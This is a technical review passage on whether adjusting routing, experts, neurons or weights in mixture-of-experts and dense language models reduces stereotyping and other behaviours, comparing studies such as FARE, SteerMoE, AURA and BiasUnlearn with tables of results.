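The associations a model gives when prompted don't always predict its decisions. Abdullah X asked eight recent models to guess the social status of people with particular Chilean surnames, then to score applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to have high status than people with common ones, but it scored the two groups of applicants almost the same. In five of the eight models, the surname's effect on decisions was within the study's preset limit of 0.10 standard deviations.

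Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive. Because nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, there was also little variation for the associations to predict. The models had detailed evidence about each applicant, which makes a stereotype less likely to affect the answer than it would be with an ambiguous question.

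Models can be biased in one task and not in another. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, told models to answer a knowledge test as people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant backgrounds. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference. When they asked the models for advice on what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons did, and the models often advised women to ask for less than men. Mixtral 8x22B, a larger relative of the Mixtral in the FARE study, had the most differences, in 34 of 100 comparisons.

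Correlations can't show whether reducing a bias in a model's probabilities would change its decisions. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* by retraining three dense models to assign similar probabilities to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers about gender. They then trained the models to predict income, employment and credit risk. Gender gaps narrowed in 23 of 27 comparisons.

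Many of the gains were small, though. In Llama 3.1, retraining reduced the average probability gap between the two answers by almost 90%, from 0.560 to 0.059. One measure of the gender gap in income predictions fell only from 0.300 to 0.280, and on credit risk the same measure worsened from 0.130 to 0.240. So a large change in probabilities can affect decisions, but the decisions may change much less than the probabilities do. If reweighting the router works similarly, a fall of about one point on CrowS-Pairs would have no visible effect on decisions.

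### What a convincing result would look like

A convincing case for routing reweighting would begin with better likelihood tests. Researchers would repair or remove faulty pairs, match sentence lengths and choose the settings on separate data. They would report how much the probability gap between the two sentences narrows, as well as which sentence is more probable. On BBQ, they would keep the labels needed for the bias score and let the model choose "unknown" by letter, so that long answers are not penalized.

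A test of generated text can show a reduction only if the unpenalised model produces stereotypes often enough. Human raters should judge the text without knowing which version of the model wrote it. The prompts should include longer tasks, and chat models should receive them in their usual format. Checking a model's written reasoning would not be enough, because Rajwal and colleagues found that bias in reasoning steps correlated only moderately with bias in the final answers, below 0.6 in most cases.

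Testing for bias in decisions about people requires matched cases like Abdullah X's, in which only the name or group changes. Researchers would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and compare the penalty with random changes to the router that damage the model about as much. If the true gap is zero, they would need about 860 matched pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the remaining gap is below 0.10 standard deviations of the paired differences.

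Researchers may save effort by starting with a decision in which an MoE model already treats groups differently. Mixtral 8x22B's weights are public, so they could penalise its demographically sensitive experts and ask it for the same salary advice again. If the gap between the salaries it suggests for men and women didn't narrow, a better CrowS-Pairs score would be of little use to someone preparing for a job interview.

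## Experiments that steer other behaviours through experts

In the FARE experiments, reweighting the router hardly changed stereotype preference or the text the models wrote. Similar interventions have had much larger effects on other behaviours, including whether a model answers from a document in its prompt, how long it reasons and which language it answers in. Several of these experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the five models in the FARE study, so differences between models don't explain the contrast.

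### Answering from a document or from memory

A model given a question and a document can answer from the document or from what it learned in training. In an example from Fayyaz and colleagues, the document states that Google developed the iPod, and the question asks who developed it. Qwen3 answered "Apple" without steering and "Google" with it. Developers who attach documents to prompts usually want answers that follow the document, a property called faithfulness, although the faithful answer here is false.

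SteerMoE finds the relevant experts using questions from SQuAD, a set of questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages. Each question produces two prompts, one with the passage and one without. SteerMoE compares routing only on the question's tokens, which are the same in both prompts. An expert's score is the share of those tokens for which the router selects it when the passage is present, minus the share when it is absent. SteerMoE then promotes experts with high scores, suppresses experts with low ones, or does both.

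The method suppressed 500 of 6,144 experts in Qwen3 and 50 of 1,024 in OLMoE, and promoted none in either model. In Mixtral, it suppressed 100 of 256 experts and promoted 10.

Five benchmarks measured faithfulness. Three come from a suite called FaithEval: documents that contradict each other, documents without the sentence that contains the answer, and documents with altered facts. The other two, CF-TriviaQA and MQuAKE, also use altered facts. A sixth test, MCTest, is ordinary reading comprehension and served as the control. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after steering:

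| Model | Contradictory documents | Answer removed | Altered facts | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
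| Mixtral 8x7B | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |
| OLMoE (instruction-tuned) | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |

Faithfulness improved in 25 of the 30 comparisons. The largest gain was Mixtral's 27 points on MQuAKE. However, Mixtral's accuracy fell by 21 points when the document did not contain the answer, where the right response is "unanswerable", and by 7 points on the control. Steering may have made Mixtral more likely to take something from the document whether or not the answer was there. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B improved on all five benchmarks with no loss on the control.

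Fayyaz and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly chosen experts on these benchmarks, but their comparison of two ways of ranking experts in Qwen3 partly makes up for this. When they ranked experts by difference in selection rate, suppressing the top 100, 200 and 500 raised MQuAKE accuracy from 81% to 86%, 93% and 97%. When they ranked experts by a ratio of odds instead, accuracy never rose above 84%, and it fell to 78% with 1,000 experts suppressed. Suppressing 500 experts is therefore not enough by itself to produce the larger gain. They also recommend choosing the number of experts by trial, so some of the gains may reflect a lucky choice of number.

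### Promoting experts for reasoning and language

Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a relative of Qwen3 that accepts images as well as text, 500 mathematics problems as text and again as pictures of the text. It solved 92.8% of the text versions and between 87.4% and 89.0% of the pictures, depending on how visually complex they were. When it failed on a picture of a problem it had solved as text, about 70% of the failures were errors in reasoning, and the rest were errors in reading the image. Xu and colleagues propose that images divert the router from the experts it would use to reason about the same problem in text, and call this "routing distraction".

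To test the idea, they looked for experts that the router selects at least 30 percentage points more often on text from a domain, such as mathematics, than on general text. Twenty examples were enough. They then tried three interventions:

- **Soft:** raise the domain experts' logits by a fraction of the layer's standard deviation.
- **Hard:** raise them to the highest logit in the layer.
- **Random:** give the soft boost to the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer.

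The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six visual benchmarks:

| Model | No intervention | Soft | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 28.65 | 31.01 | 29.38 | 27.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 59.24 | 60.72 | 56.42 | 56.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 47.93 | 49.10 | 44.68 | 47.14 |

Only the soft boost helped all three models. Its largest gain on any single benchmark was 3.17 points, for Kimi-VL on MathVerse, a test with geometric figures and graphs. The choice of experts mattered even within mathematics. When Xu and colleagues used school arithmetic to pick the experts for MathVerse, Qwen3-VL's gain fell from 1.91 points to 0.25, and Llama 4 Scout's gain of 1.02 points became a loss of 1.01.

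Some of the gains amount to only one or two questions. Qwen3-VL's chemistry scores would correspond to 39 correct answers out of 93 without the boost and 41 with it. Xu and colleagues also tuned the layers and strength for each model. The consistent advantage over random experts is better evidence than any single gain.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a similar soft boost in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They recorded which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B uses for mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Then, while the model solved problems in six other languages, they raised the logits of middle-layer experts that neither English nor Chinese dominates. The boost was larger for experts that the model used more for the source language, either English or Chinese. With English as the source, average accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. Accuracy in Swahili rose from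 52.8% to 60.0%, while accuracy in Japanese and German did not change.

The scores change in steps of 0.8 points, which is consistent with 125 problems per language. If so, the average gain is equivalent to 14 more correct answers out of 750, nine of them in Swahili. Chen and colleagues report the results at the best boost strength, which favours the method. Applying the boost to early or late layers instead lowered accuracy.

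### What suppression can and can't do

FARE only penalises experts, so the closest comparison is with experiments that suppress them. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used suppression to shorten the long working that reasoning models write before an answer. These models often reach the answer early and then check it repeatedly. GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence of the working as one of six behaviours, such as planning, calculating or questioning an earlier step. An expert's score for a behaviour is how much more often the router selects it in sentences with that label than overall.

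The experts to suppress were chosen on development problems, and the choice was tested on separate ones. Across four models and four benchmarks, output became shorter in all 16 combinations, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Suppressing random sets of the same size made output longer in 14 of the 16. Suppressing the right experts can therefore be enough to change generated text substantially.

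An expert's association with a behaviour does not show what suppressing that expert will do, so Wang and colleagues had to find the right experts by trial and error. Suppressing self-questioning experts lengthened Qwen3's output by 5%, even though repeated checking looks like excessive self-questioning. Suppressing calculation experts lengthened it by 52%. Only suppressing planning experts shortened the output, by 22% when 200 of them were suppressed. Most planning sentences came after the first answer, where a new plan usually starts another round of checks.

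Chen and colleagues found sharper effects when they masked experts that Qwen3 uses mainly for one language. They masked at most 15 experts per layer, in five layers at a time. Masking the Swahili experts in the first five layers cut accuracy on Swahili mathematics problems from 54.8% to 6.8%. Masking the French experts in the last five layers raised French accuracy slightly but cut the score for answering in French from 88.0% to 3.6%. Masking other languages' experts had little effect on either measure, and masking in the middle layers changed little for most languages.

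These languages seem to depend on separable groups of experts. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested how common such groups are in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They drew up six groups of 16 experts from routing records and registered in advance what each group should affect. A group counted as a module if masking it met two conditions:

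1. It did more harm to its own domain than masking random groups of 16 did (the average of about ten draws plus two standard deviations).
2. It did no more than a third as much harm to any related domain.

Harm is the rise in average loss per token, in nats:

| Group | Harm to its own domain | Threshold from random groups | Largest harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
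| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Masking five of the six expert groups did more harm than masking random ones, but only the Arabic group was clearly selective once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Masking it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. The mathematics group looked selective when judged by the probability of a worked solution, but the accuracy results were less clear, since masking it lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics questions and 11 on general ones. These accuracy tests used only 25 and 80 questions.

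The test may underestimate modularity, because the researchers appear to have defined each group as a list of 16 expert numbers and masked those same numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next, so the test could miss a module whose experts have different numbers in different layers.

Suppressing a single expert often does very little. Athmaram and colleagues removed one religion expert from one layer of Qwen3 and tested the model on 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert (the 95% interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less). With controls matched on the size of the expert's output, the difference was 0.09 points. They couldn't learn much from a similar test on clock times, because the model already gave the right kind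 of token a probability of 99.98%.

An exception comes from a small model with unusually simple experts, each of which can add to a token's vector in only one direction. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) blocked one expert linked to words such as "before" and "after", and the probability of words about time fell by 33.7%. Blocking a geography expert had a similar effect (23.2%), but blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost none, because the model rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control because each layer uses only about 12 of its 1,024 experts per token, so a random one is usually idle. The FARE models have far fewer and more complex experts.

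### When probabilities change but the text doesn't

Steering can change word probabilities as intended and still barely change the text. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted religion experts, for example, religious words became more likely but the model's writing hardly changed. Steering formats had a much larger effect. In Python code, a colon often comes before a type such as "int", while in a clock time it comes before digits. When they forced the colon in code through the experts that Qwen3 uses for clock times, digits rose from 8.7% of the output to 79.2%, compared with 1.8% when they used a random path.

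They suggest that a format reinforces itself, because one digit makes the next more likely. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%. A stereotyped association is probably more like a topic than a format, since one stereotyped word doesn't usually lead to more of them in the rest of a text. An intervention might therefore clearly lower CrowS-Pairs scores but leave most of the text a model writes unchanged.

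The results also varied by model. In Qwen1.5-MoE, promoting religion experts made religious words 3.2 times as likely as promoting a random path did, but the ratio was only 1.3 in OLMoE and 0.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Format steering failed in OLMoE until Athmaram and colleagues kept the total weight of the selected experts at its normal level. The share of digits then rose from 4% to 28%, so the scale of the layer's output can hide the effect of choosing different experts.

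### Why stereotypes might respond less

A comparison within Qwen3-30B-A3B avoids differences between models, though the outcomes are on different scales:

| Study | Outcome | Change to the router | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Stereotype preference | Penalises sensitive experts in three layers | Down 0.8 points |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Faithfulness to a document | Suppresses 500 experts | Up 4 to 17 points |
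| Wang and colleagues | Length of output | Suppresses 200 experts | Down 22% |
| Chen and colleagues | Answering in French | Masks at most 75 experts in the last five layers | Score falls from 88.0% to 3.6% |
| Athmaram and colleagues | Probability of religious words | Promotes one expert in each of 16 layers | 7.1 times the result with random experts |

Lee and colleagues point out that methods such as SteerMoE choose experts by their association with the target behaviour, whereas φ uses only the experts' response to demographic words. The faithfulness experiment fits this distinction less well than it seems to. Its prompts differ in whether a document is present, not in whether the model follows it, so its experts are also chosen by their response to the input. Xu and colleagues chose experts by subject and Chen and colleagues by language, both with some success, so choosing experts by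 what they respond to can evidently work for some targets.

The planning experiment is better evidence for choosing experts by behaviour, because its labels describe what the model was doing as it wrote. Hu and colleagues' finding that turning down driver experts hurt mathematics more than turning down domain experts also supports this approach. Neither experiment involved stereotypes. A comparable test would have the model write passages, label each one as stereotyped or not, compare the routing between the two groups, and test the experts identified this way on separate prompts.

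Promoting only a few experts can have a large effect because each one receives so much weight. When Athmaram and colleagues gave the religion expert only an equal share of one eighth, its effect disappeared. FARE spreads the probability it removes over all the remaining experts, so it rarely gives any of them a dominant weight. But the faithfulness and planning results in Qwen3 came from suppression alone, so promotion isn't necessary for steering.

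Lee and colleagues' inverted profile is their closest test of whether promoting sensitive experts raises stereotype preference, though not a direct one. In Qwen3 it kept only the most sensitive experts, excluding 119 to 126 of the 128 in each adjusted layer. Stereotype preference fell by 1.3 points, when it should have risen if those experts carried the stereotypes. Excluding so many experts also disturbs the model in other ways, so the result counts against this explanation without ruling it out.

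If several experts can supply the same association, removing a few of them will do little. The single-expert test on religious words fits this redundancy explanation, and so do two other results. Masking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+ lowered accuracy on a general test by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse, and Engmann and colleagues' removals in OLMoE's layer 8 also did little harm. But redundancy has limits, since masking a few dozen experts stopped Qwen3 from answering in French.

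The size of the intervention matters here. FARE changed the set of selected experts for 99.4% of tokens in Qwen3's adjusted layers, but the average overlap between the old and new sets implies that nearly five of the original eight experts usually stayed. The hard masks removed at most 30 experts from the whole model, whereas SteerMoE needed 200 to achieve most of its gain on MQuAKE. Lee and colleagues could test for redundancy by masking 100, 200 and 500 high-φ experts in Qwen3 and comparing the results with those from masking random sets of the same sizes. If redundancy hid the effect, masking the high-φ sets should lower stereotype preference more than masking the random ones as the sets grow.

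**Stereotypes may be spread across the network.** None of these experiments tests this explanation, but the modularity results make it plausible, because Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics shares experts with other kinds of reasoning. A stereotype has no vocabulary of its own, since it links a group to a trait and the model needs the words for both in many ordinary sentences. Promoting religion experts across all the middle layers also worked much better than promoting only the few that Chinese and English religious words share, so even a simple topic seems to depend on many layers.

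To distinguish this explanation from redundancy, researchers would have to choose experts by their measured effect on stereotyped sentences and suppress increasingly large sets of them across all layers. They would also need to intervene on attention and shared experts, which FARE leaves alone. If stereotype preference fell only when reading comprehension also fell, developers could not reduce stereotypes without harming comprehension, whichever experts they chose.

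## Experiments that reduce bias by other means

Researchers have moved bias scores much further than FARE did, mostly by changing a model's weights. One 2025 method lowered the StereoSet stereotype score of Mistral-7B, a dense model, from 65.2 to 49.9, where 50 is parity. FARE moved no model's CrowS-Pairs preference by more than 1.3 points. Methods that turn down single neurons have had more mixed results. Nearly all of this work used models that the FARE study didn't test, so comparisons with FARE are rough. The exception is an instruction to be unbiased, which Lee and colleagues tried on all five of their models.

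### Damping the neurons that detect toxic text

The method most like FARE's graded penalty dates from 2024. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, turn down parts of dense models according to how well each part detects toxic text. They call these parts experts, but each one is a single neuron (one number that a layer computes), not a whole sub-network. Their method, AURA, has three steps:

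1. Run the model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia, and record each neuron's highest value in each comment.
2. Calculate the neuron's AUROC, the probability that its value is higher for a random toxic comment than for a random non-toxic one. A neuron that can't tell them apart scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.
3. Multiply the value of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by α = 2(1 − AUROC), and leave the others alone.

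A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its value, one with 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, is set to zero. The rule has no strength setting to tune, and a developer can build the factors into the weights permanently.

Suau and colleagues tested AURA by having the models continue 5,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and using a classifier to rate the toxicity of the text. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia. They also tried switching neurons off completely, varying the number of neurons and reporting the lowest toxicity they could reach while perplexity rose by less than 2.

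| Model | Toxicity, unchanged model | Toxicity, AURA | Toxicity, switching off | Perplexity, unchanged model | Perplexity, AURA | Perplexity, switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 29.07 | 28.11 | 28.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.346 | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.389 | 7.39 | 7.63 | 7.38 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.290 | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
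| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 0.341 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 5.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 0.131 | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

AURA cut toxicity by 24% to 54%. Perplexity fell slightly in GPT-2 XL, rose by 3% to 12% in five other models, and rose by 33% in Llama 2.

Damping was not always better than switching neurons off. In Mistral-7B, switching them off reduced toxicity more and raised perplexity less. In Llama 2, it also reduced toxicity more, but it lowered the model's average score on five common-sense tests from 53.1% to 48.9%, while AURA lowered it to 52.9%. Damping's main advantage is that it doesn't require a search for the right number of neurons. When Suau and colleagues switched off every neuron in MPT-7B that scored above 0.5, perplexity rose above 1,000, whereas damping the same neurons with AURA raised it by 0.34.

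Two further results support AURA more strongly than anything in the FARE study supports φ. When Suau and colleagues damped random neurons in MPT-7B, perplexity rose and toxicity hardly changed, so the choice of neurons mattered. They also found that AURA raised perplexity by a median of 193 on toxic comments, the text they wanted to make less likely, but by an average of only 0.59 on non-toxic text.

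AURA and FARE both apply a fixed list of graded penalties to every token, so this shared feature can't explain why FARE is weak. But AURA scores neurons on the unwanted text itself, while φ scores experts on words that name a group. AURA also weakens a neuron without replacing it, while FARE's router brings in another expert that may supply the same association. Toxicity may also be an easier target, since insults use distinctive words. Suau and colleagues expect AURA to work for other concepts but tested only toxicity.

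### Two studies of stereotype neurons

In 2026, two studies tried suppressing neurons linked to stereotypes and came to opposite conclusions.

In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) report that they reduced bias by switching off neurons in four versions of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and five fine-tuned copies. They extracted 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, such as the claim that young people lack a work ethic. GPT-4o mini then wrote ten sentences for each stereotype, with a blank where the group should be. The researchers used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the stereotyped group in the blank. Only one to three neurons per stereotype stood out in the original BERT models. Setting the selected neurons to zero, 13 to 20 on average for each kind of bias,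 made the models much less confident in the stereotyped answers.

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, found almost no effect in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, which write text one token at a time, as the FARE models do. In the first experiment, D'Souza looked for neurons in GPT-2 with much higher values on stereotypical StereoSet options than on the alternatives. Some ratios between the two exceeded 700,000, probably because the denominator was close to zero. D'Souza then switched off 300 of the highest-ranked neurons one at a time. This changed the likelihood of the stereotype by an average of 0.03% or less, and between 41% and 51% of the neurons in each part of the model had an effect in the wrong direction.

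In the second experiment, D'Souza trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, to recognise which of two sentences was stereotypical. The probe was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Without the roughly 5% of neurons it relied on most, it did no better than chance. But switching off the high-ranking neurons in the models themselves barely changed the models' preferences.

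| | Voria and colleagues | D'Souza |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT | GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B |
| Basis for choosing neurons | Contribution to the probability of the stereotyped group | Response to stereotypical text, or usefulness to a probe |
| Measure | Perplexity on stereotyped sentences | StereoSet stereotype score |
| Effect of suppression | Perplexity rose for every kind of bias | 55.97 → 55.85 (GPT-2), 58.22 → 57.68 (Llama) |
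| Cost | No accuracy lost on three classification tasks after fine-tuning | Language-modelling score 90.78 → 90.66 (GPT-2), 91.14 → 90.97 (Llama) |

These results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Voria and colleagues never compare the stereotyped group with another group. Suppressing the neurons could make "young people" and "old people" less likely in the blank by the same proportion, which would raise perplexity but leave the stereotype intact. Perplexity should also rise somewhat because of how they chose the neurons. If a neuron raises the probability of a word in a set of sentences, setting the neuron to zero will usually lower that probability, whether or not the sentences are stereotypes.

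The effect was not very specific either. As a control, Voria and colleagues used sentences about other kinds of bias, for example suppressing the neurons for age and then testing sentences about religion. For the larger cased version of BERT, they report a perplexity figure of 1.71 on the target sentences and 1.31 on the control sentences. They interpret 1.71 as a rise of about 70%. On that reading, the figure of 0.97 for one fine-tuned model would be a fall, but their test statistic (3,321, the maximum for 81 comparisons) implies that perplexity rose in every comparison. The figures are consistent only if 1.71 means a rise of 171%, in which case perplexity on the control sentences more than doubled.

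The effect on accuracy is also less clear than their summary suggests. They report a loss of at most two or three percentage points, but BERT without fine-tuning lost 46 points on a sentiment task and 40 on a task about tone. Those drops may mean little, because that model had never learned either task. The fine-tuned models are the fairer test, and their accuracy did not change on either task.

D'Souza's experiment is the better guide to FARE, since it used the same type of model and measured which of two sentences the model prefers. It also found the same gap between detection and control. D'Souza attributes this gap to redundancy, since many other neurons carry the same information and each layer adds its output to a vector that already contains it. In GPT-2, a probe could identify the stereotypical sentence with 73% accuracy from the word vectors alone, before the first layer had processed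 them. But the probe may only have learned which words tend to appear in stereotypes, such as "dirty" rather than "clean", so its accuracy doesn't show that the word vectors link those words to a particular group.

Neither study tried the most informative combination, which would be to choose neurons in a text-generating model by their effect on the gap between the two sentences and then test them on new pairs.

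### How far changing the weights can go

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents BiasUnlearn, which trains a small set of additional weights to make stereotypical sentences less likely, keep anti-stereotypical ones likely, and keep predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias falls below 50, the method swaps the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences for that kind and continues training, so that the model doesn't end up with the opposite bias.

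Liu and colleagues compare it with BiasEdit, the method of Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*. BiasEdit trains small "editor" networks that calculate changes to the weights in a few layers. The table shows StereoSet results for both methods on the same four dense models:

| Model | Stereotype score before | After BiasEdit | After BiasUnlearn | Language-modelling score, BiasEdit (points) | Language-modelling score, BiasUnlearn (points) |
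|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 | 53.9 | 50.8 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 | 54.2 | 50.6 | −3.1 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | −13.6 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 45.2 | 51.7 | −26.1 | −0.4 |

BiasEdit damaged the two larger models badly, and that damage could account for part of the apparent reduction in their bias. The BiasEdit paper reports a smaller but still large loss for Llama 3 8B, of 10.0 to 13.4 points depending on the kind of bias. The model's accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 70.0% to 65.2%.

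Damage to the model is a much less likely explanation for BiasUnlearn's results, because its language-modelling scores hardly changed. Those scores depend on the part of the training that protects anti-stereotypical sentences. When Liu and colleagues left it out, GPT-2 Large still reached a stereotype score of 47.6, but its language-modelling score dropped to 57.7, not far above chance.

StereoSet is a favorable test for both methods because both learned from it. BiasUnlearn trained on one part of the dataset and was scored on another. BiasEdit calculates its weight changes from the same sentences that Xu and colleagues then use to test the model. Its results therefore show that it can remove stereotypes identified in advance, but not that it makes a model fairer in general.

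CrowS-Pairs is a harder test for BiasUnlearn because none of its sentences were in the training data. Mistral-7B's score fell from 69.5 to 51.4 for religion, from 63.0 to 51.2 for gender and from 54.7 to 47.2 for race. By contrast, simply training Mistral-7B on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences brought its StereoSet score to 47.6 but raised its CrowS-Pairs score for religion to 71.4. However, Liu and colleagues tested different saved versions of each model on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and the choice of version may have made the method look better than it is.

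The change also reduced bias in generated text. GPT-4 judged continuations written by the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and the share it rated as biased fell by half for gender (0.50 to 0.25) and by about 40% for race and religion. The improvement was smaller in a conversation test, and negligible for gender (0.22 to 0.21). The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.83 to 7.68. Liu and colleagues don't report perplexity, and StereoSet's language-modelling score is too coarse to rule out a perplexity increase as large as the one FARE caused.

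These models are dense, so the same training might not work on an MoE model. But the results show that measured stereotyping can fall a lot without ruining a model, which makes it harder to blame FARE's weak results on the benchmarks. An obvious next experiment is to apply BiasUnlearn to OLMoE three times, training additional weights only in the routers, only in the experts and only in the attention steps. If training the routers alone left the score near 0.68 while training the experts worked, choosing among the existing experts would be the wrong kind of intervention.

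### Asking the model to be unbiased

A developer can also put an instruction in front of the text. Lee and colleagues tried two. One was "Please respond without any bias based on gender, race, religion, or other demographics." The other gave the model a role as a fair and unbiased assistant. The table shows the change in CrowS-Pairs stereotype preference, in points:

| Model | Instruction | Role |
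|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMoE | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| Mixtral | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 | +3.4 | +1.3 |

The instruction raised stereotype preference in all five models. The changes in OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE are only about 8 and 11 pairs, so they could be chance. Qwen3's change of about 51 pairs is probably real, because it would be roughly three standard deviations even if the model's preference had flipped on a fifth of all pairs.

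Nobody has tested why this happens. The instruction calls for an unbiased response, but models don't write a response in CrowS-Pairs. Without chat formatting, the models may have processed the instruction as the opening of a document about discrimination, where stereotypes are more likely to appear.

The result is therefore weak evidence about instructions in ordinary use. Suau and colleagues put requests for harmless text in front of prompts for Falcon-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, and measured the toxicity of its output. Toxicity fell by about 22% on average with the requests alone and by 57% when AURA was added. An instruction can evidently help when a model is writing a reply, at least with toxicity.

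### Training the router for fairness

FARE adjusts an already trained router. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (Hwang, 2026) instead builds fairness into the training of an MoE model called FAMoE. The model classifies photos of celebrities' faces, for example as attractive or not. Its training differs from standard training in two ways.

The first difference is that photos from rare combinations of label and group count for more. If the training data had 4,000 photos of women labelled attractive and 1,000 of men, each of the men's photos would count four times as much. The second is a reward for spreading the router's weights g over the four experts, which the training measures by their entropy:

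H = −Σ gᵢ log gᵢ.

With four experts, the routing entropy is highest, at 1.39, when each expert gets 25%, and falls to 0.17 when one gets 97% and the others 1% each. Hwang aims to stop the router from sending each demographic group to its own few experts.

For the "attractive" label, Hwang measured the difference in accuracy between men and women among photos with the same correct label. The average gap was 13.3 points with ordinary training and 4.2 when training gave more weight to photos with rare combinations. Adding the router reward reduced it only to 4.1. Overall accuracy was 81.0% with ordinary training, 79.6% with the weighting, and 80.0% with both the weighting and the reward. Nearly all of the reduction in the gap therefore came from weighting the training photos, which doesn't require a router.

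The design also depends on conditions that a frozen language model doesn't meet. Hwang trains the image encoder, the experts and the router together, so the experts can adapt to the photos they receive, whereas the experts in FARE can't change. FAMoE also has one layer of four experts and uses all of them on every photo. A model like Qwen3 selects only a few of its experts for each token, so if its router spread probability more evenly, most of the redistributed probability would go to experts that never process the token.

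Bias also means different things in the two studies. Each photo in Hwang's data has a correct label and a recorded group, so researchers can compare accuracy between groups and give rare combinations of label and group more weight. Most tokens in a language model's training text belong to no demographic group, and a CrowS-Pairs sentence has no correct answer. To use Hwang's method on a language model, researchers would first have to decide which passages count as rare combinations, such as sentences about female engineers, and then train both the experts and the router on them.
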